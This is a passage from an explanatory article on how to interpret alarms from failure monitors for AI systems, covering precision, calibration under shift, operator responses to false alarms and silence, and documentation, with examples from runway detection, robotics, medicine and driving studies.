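The failure rate among silent cases can overstate the harm the monitor does, because people would have missed some of those failures anyway. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calculates the difference for breast screening, where an AI system could rule out scans so that no radiologist has to read them. Among 85,220 ruled-out scans, 223 (0.26%) showed cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of these in ordinary care, so relying on the AI would have added 141 missed cancers (0.17%). Radiologists had also missed 66 cancers in scans that the AI did not rule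 out. If they found between 10% and 70% of these when they had fewer scans to read, the net increase in missed cancers would fall to between 0.16% and 0.11%.

### When shift changes the monitor too

The 20% column assumes that the monitor still detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs. A shift that makes the model fail more often can change both rates. The box-abstraction monitor on the runway detector is an extreme case. These figures follow from the rates that Dario and colleagues published:

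| | Ordinary images | Heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 82% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 6% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 46% |
| Alarm precision | 38% | 36% |
| Failure rate among silent cases | 18% | 89% |

Alarm precision barely changed under heavy noise, but the alarms became misleading. On ordinary images, the probability of failure rose from 20% to 38% given an alarm. Under heavy noise, it fell from 82% to 36%, so an operator who discarded the flagged images and trusted the rest would have kept the worse ones.

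If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed at their ordinary values, alarm precision under heavy noise would have been about 91%. Putting a new failure rate into the formula therefore gives a forecast, which the evaluator can confirm only by measuring both rates in the new conditions.

### What each kind of alarm means

The runway detector has three monitors, and an alarm from each one means something different:

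| What the monitor checks | What an alarm means |
|---|---|
| The aircraft's position and attitude | The aircraft is outside the conditions the system was built for |
| Brightness and other image properties | The image is unlike the training images |
| The network's internal values | The network is behaving unlike it did when its detections were correct |

The first monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which Dario and colleagues quote, defines this as the conditions in which a component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including limits on environment, place and time of day. An alarm from this monitor can be justified even if the detector finds the runway. In the test, the detector failed about as often outside the approach cone (22% of images) as inside it (20%), but the team had removed images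 from outside the cone from the training set, and no one had designed the system to handle them. The operator can check the alarm against the aircraft's instruments and correct the approach.

An alarm about brightness or contrast points to the camera, the light or the weather. The operator would get the same alarm even if a much better detector were handling the image well.

An alarm based on the network's internal values is closer to what the operator cares about but harder to explain. Dario and colleagues note that a monitor that uses these values can't distinguish an unusual input from a normal one that the network has processed incorrectly.

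The order of the checks also affects what the operator learns. The team ran the approach-cone check first, then the image check, and the internal check only after the detector had run. An image that fails the first check goes no further, so the operator learns only that reason for rejecting it, though there may be others.

### Why a score is not a probability

Many monitors output scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities of failure. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of failure, so that, for example, 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are failures. Checking calibration requires labelled cases, and the result applies only to similar data.

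A change in the failure rate is enough to break calibration. Suppose a score is calibrated at a failure rate of 1%. The rate then rises to 20%, while the scores of failures and of correct outputs keep their distributions. The odds of failure at every score are now higher by a factor of

(20/80) / (1/99) = 24.75

A score of 0.10 used to mean 1 to 9 odds of failure, but it now means 2.75 to 1, or a 73% chance. An engineer who knew the new failure rate could correct for this. But if the shift also changes the distributions, as the noise did for the runway monitor, the correction no longer works and the engineer needs new labelled data to recalibrate the score.

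### Finding the cause of an alarm

Even a real alarm leaves the operator to find out what went wrong, and the right response depends on the cause. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines (2026)* audited 606 flags that an automatic checker had raised on answers to cardiology questions:

| Cause of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contained a false claim | 284 | 47% |
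| The checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Sources differed | 50 | 8% |
| Guideline versions did not match | 37 | 6% |

The operator has to correct the answer if the claim is false, check which guideline applies if there is a version mismatch, and leave the answer unchanged if the checker made an error, but the alarm is the same in all three cases. The study also grouped the flags into 160 separate audit entries, of which 59 were false claims. Precision is 37% when counted by entry and 47% when counted by flag, so the operator needs to know which unit a precision figure uses.

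Checking whether a flag recurred across the study's four set-ups helped somewhat in separating real errors from false alarms. Flags were correct 56% of the time for entries flagged in all four set-ups, against 26% for entries flagged in only one. Most of the confirmed false claims were only slightly wrong, for example in a numerical cut-off, so a hurried reader could easily dismiss a correct flag as another checker error.

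### Detecting an error without predicting the outcome

A monitor can detect an error without indicating whether the error will matter. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested these two abilities separately. They gave small language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. A probe then read the model's internal values.

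They calculated two AUROCs. The first measures how well the probe separates problems with a planted error from clean ones. The second uses only problems with a planted error and measures how well the probe identifies those that the model got right without the error but wrong with it.

| Model | Detecting the planted error | Predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
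| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probe raised an alarm on 96–100% of the problems with a planted error, whether or not the model answered correctly, so an alarm was almost useless for predicting whether the final answer was correct. Asking the models how confident they were did not help either. They almost always reported very high or very low confidence, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

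The test has two limitations. The models solved at most 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so the errors could spoil few correct answers, and the second column is imprecise. The planted errors could also be detected from the text itself. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read only the average of the input embeddings, before the network had processed them, had an AUROC of about 0.91. The probe did still detect kinds of error absent from its training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 for every model and kind.

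Goel and colleagues then tried three automatic responses to an alarm. These are the results for 65 problems on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Recompute the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several continuations and keep the one the probe finds least suspicious | 4 | 1 |

According to the abstract, rechecking also broke correct answers, but the detailed results show no effect. Recomputing rescued the most answers and broke nearly as many. Its value seemed to depend on the kind of error. It rescued seven answers and broke one when the planted error was a wrong unit, but rescued two and broke four when the error was a percentage taken from the wrong base. These differences are only suggestive, since there were just 9 to 16 problems of each kind. A system would also need to know the kind of error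 to exploit them, and the alarm does not identify it.

Recomputing the step also reduced the share of problems with an alarm from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount. The fact that an alarm stops after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

### Warnings for a robot arm

Mahato and Ren (2026) connected a monitor's alarms to a robot's actions in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. OpenVLA is an openly released policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, it succeeded in 57 of 100 ordinary episodes, but in 17 of 100 when a black patch covered part of each image. A linear probe on its internal values predicted whether the robot would fail within the next 15 steps, with an AUROC of 0.972 and an average precision of 0.352.

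The AUROC is less impressive than it looks because it comes from failed episodes only, so it measures how well the probe separates the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier ones. If many of these failures were timeouts, a step counter could do the same, but Mahato and Ren did not test one. They also warn that neighbouring steps from one episode may have been split between the training and test data. When the camera image jittered instead, the same probe's AUROC was only about 0.7.

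The probe's output also looks like a probability but isn't one, because training gave equal total weight to steps that precede a failure and steps that don't, as if half of all steps preceded a failure. If only 3% do, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a 3% chance of failure, even if the fit were otherwise perfect.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary episodes and required two consecutive steps above it. On ordinary images, a warning was active during only 2.6% of steps, but this amounted to 3.3 warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43% of ordinary episodes, but an operator responding to each one would be interrupted about three times per task.

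They then tried three responses on the images with the black patch:

| Response to a warning | Warnings per episode | Steps from first warning to failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, score only recorded | – | – | 0.972 |
| Substitute a neutral action | 10.0 | 182 | 0.815 |
| Repeat the last action | 8.4 | 197 | 0.740 |
| Stop the episode | 0.9 | – | not comparable |

The first warning came 180 to 200 steps before the failure, although the probe was trained to predict failure within about 15 steps. An operator who took the warning to mean "about to fail" would expect the failure far too soon. The AUROC also fell once the warnings affected the robot, so a monitor tested on recordings may perform differently when someone acts on its alarms.

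Stopping at the first warning ended about 91 of the 100 episodes. Without a monitor, the robot failed in 83. If the monitored episodes would otherwise have had the same outcomes, at least eight of those stopped would have succeeded. Mahato and Ren report no task success rates for the other two responses, so it isn't clear whether either helped. They describe all three as diagnostic and say that a usable system would need real recovery actions, such as retrying, changing the viewpoint or asking for help.

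### How people respond to false alarms

When a person has to respond to an alarm, its effect also depends on earlier alarms. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, had 80 people drive in a simulator that warned them of an ambulance or police car approaching from behind. Each driver received three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was real delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average, while those whose first alert was false delayed it by 8.5 seconds when the first real one came.

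By the third alert, when every driver had received one real and one false alert, the order no longer made a significant difference to the delays, which were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds. A false alarm may therefore do the most damage when it is the operator's first experience of the system, though three alerts in half an hour can't show what happens over months.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) separated misses from false alarms. Drivers watched short dashboard camera clips and responded as soon as they noticed a hazard. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and a beep accompanied 80% of them. The beeps sped up responses by up to 400 milliseconds.

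The second experiment added clips without hazards, so that some beeps were false. The beeps now gave no measurable benefit, whether they were right 80% or 50% of the time. The false alarms may not be the only reason, because hazards also became less common, and the drivers already located about 93% of them correctly. The system that was right 80% of the time was still far more precise than most real ones could be, because half the clips contained a hazard. If only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only 4% of its beeps were real.

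Operators may also ignore alarms that are accurate but unhelpful. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that doesn't occur, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they don't account for the context. When the runway system flags a foggy image on which the detector is right, the evaluator counts a false alarm, but to the pilot it's a nuisance alarm. Recalibrating the image check would not remove it, because the image really is unusual and the check is designed to flag unusual images.

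People also overrule correct alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system was the first reader of mammograms and a radiologist was the second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had flagged. Most of the missed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a failure monitor, a system that displayed a low-confidence warning next to its own diagnosis. Eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without the system. Overall, it raised the share of cancers they detected from 83% to 89%. But in 19 readings, both the system and the pathologist missed a cancer, and the warning was on screen every time. The pathologists had diagnosed five of those 19 correctly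 without the system. Less experienced pathologists tended to follow the system's most serious mistakes. The warning may have been easy to disregard because it appeared beside a definite diagnosis.

### How people respond to silence

Operators can become less vigilant when no alarm sounds, but they don't always. In Song and Wolfe's first experiment, drivers responded to hazards that came without a beep about as fast as in a separate session with no beeps. The drivers knew, however, that every clip would require a response, and operators watching a reliable system are rarely in that position.

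In a simulated air traffic control task in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 participants used software that missed 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. For half of them, the software normally resolved conflicts by itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths and left the decision to them. The first group took longer to resolve the missed conflicts. Participants in both groups resolved fewer of these when they reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual. No group worked without software, so the study doesn't show how much the lack of an alert itself worsened performance.

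Medical readers also often accept an AI system's result when it flags nothing. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the system in 70% of the cases where it wrongly found nothing. They would have missed some of these abnormalities on their own, so 70% is an upper limit on how often the system's error caused them to miss one. Overall, the system greatly improved their accuracy.

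One safeguard is to keep checking some silent cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI (2026)* simulated this for the main food-aid programme in the United States, where an AI system flags payments that may be wrong. The table shows how many jurisdictions would reach their target:

| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Review of flagged cases only | Ordinary review kept as well |
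|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Keeping the ordinary review helped more than perfecting the AI, because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error at all. These results come from assumed rates rather than field measurements. The operator can also use a random sample of cases that raised no alarm to estimate the detection rate.

### What the documentation should contain

An operator can't work out most of this from the alarm, so the monitor's documentation has to include it. The right-hand column gives the entries for the runway team's box-abstraction monitor, based on its published results.

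| What to state | Box-abstraction monitor |
|---|---|
| What an alarm means | The network's internal values differ from those behind its correct detections |
| What counts as a failure, and what one alarm covers | A missed runway or a badly placed box; one image |
| Detection and false-alarm rates, with counts | About 90 of 450 failures (20%); about 150 of 1,770 correct outputs (8%) |
| Alarm precision and failure rate among silent cases, at each plausible failure rate | 38% and 18% if the detector fails on 20% of images; 2.4% and 0.9% if it fails on 1% and the monitor's own rates stay the same |
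| Whether the score is a calibrated probability, and on which data | No; the monitor gives only an alarm or no alarm |
| Conditions tested | Synthetic images of 79 runways, plus five kinds of corruption at three strengths |
| Conditions in which the alarm misleads | Heavy noise, where silent images fail more often than flagged ones |
| Conditions not tested | Real footage and real weather |
| Model version | One trained detector; check the monitor again after any update |
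| What to do after an alarm, and how much time there is | Reject the image; no further action or deadline specified |
| Whether that response improves outcomes, and its cost | Effect on landings not measured; the monitor rejects 6.6% of all images although the detector is right |
| How often someone checks silent cases | Not specified |

Developers can fill in most of these rows from an ordinary labelled test. The rows about the response also require data on what the operator does and what happens next. The availability cost measured on single images is a poor estimate of the harm from interrupting a landing. The randomised trial proposed in *EgoOddball* is one way to measure the benefit of acting on an alarm. Until someone runs such a trial for a given system, its documentation should list that benefit as unknown.
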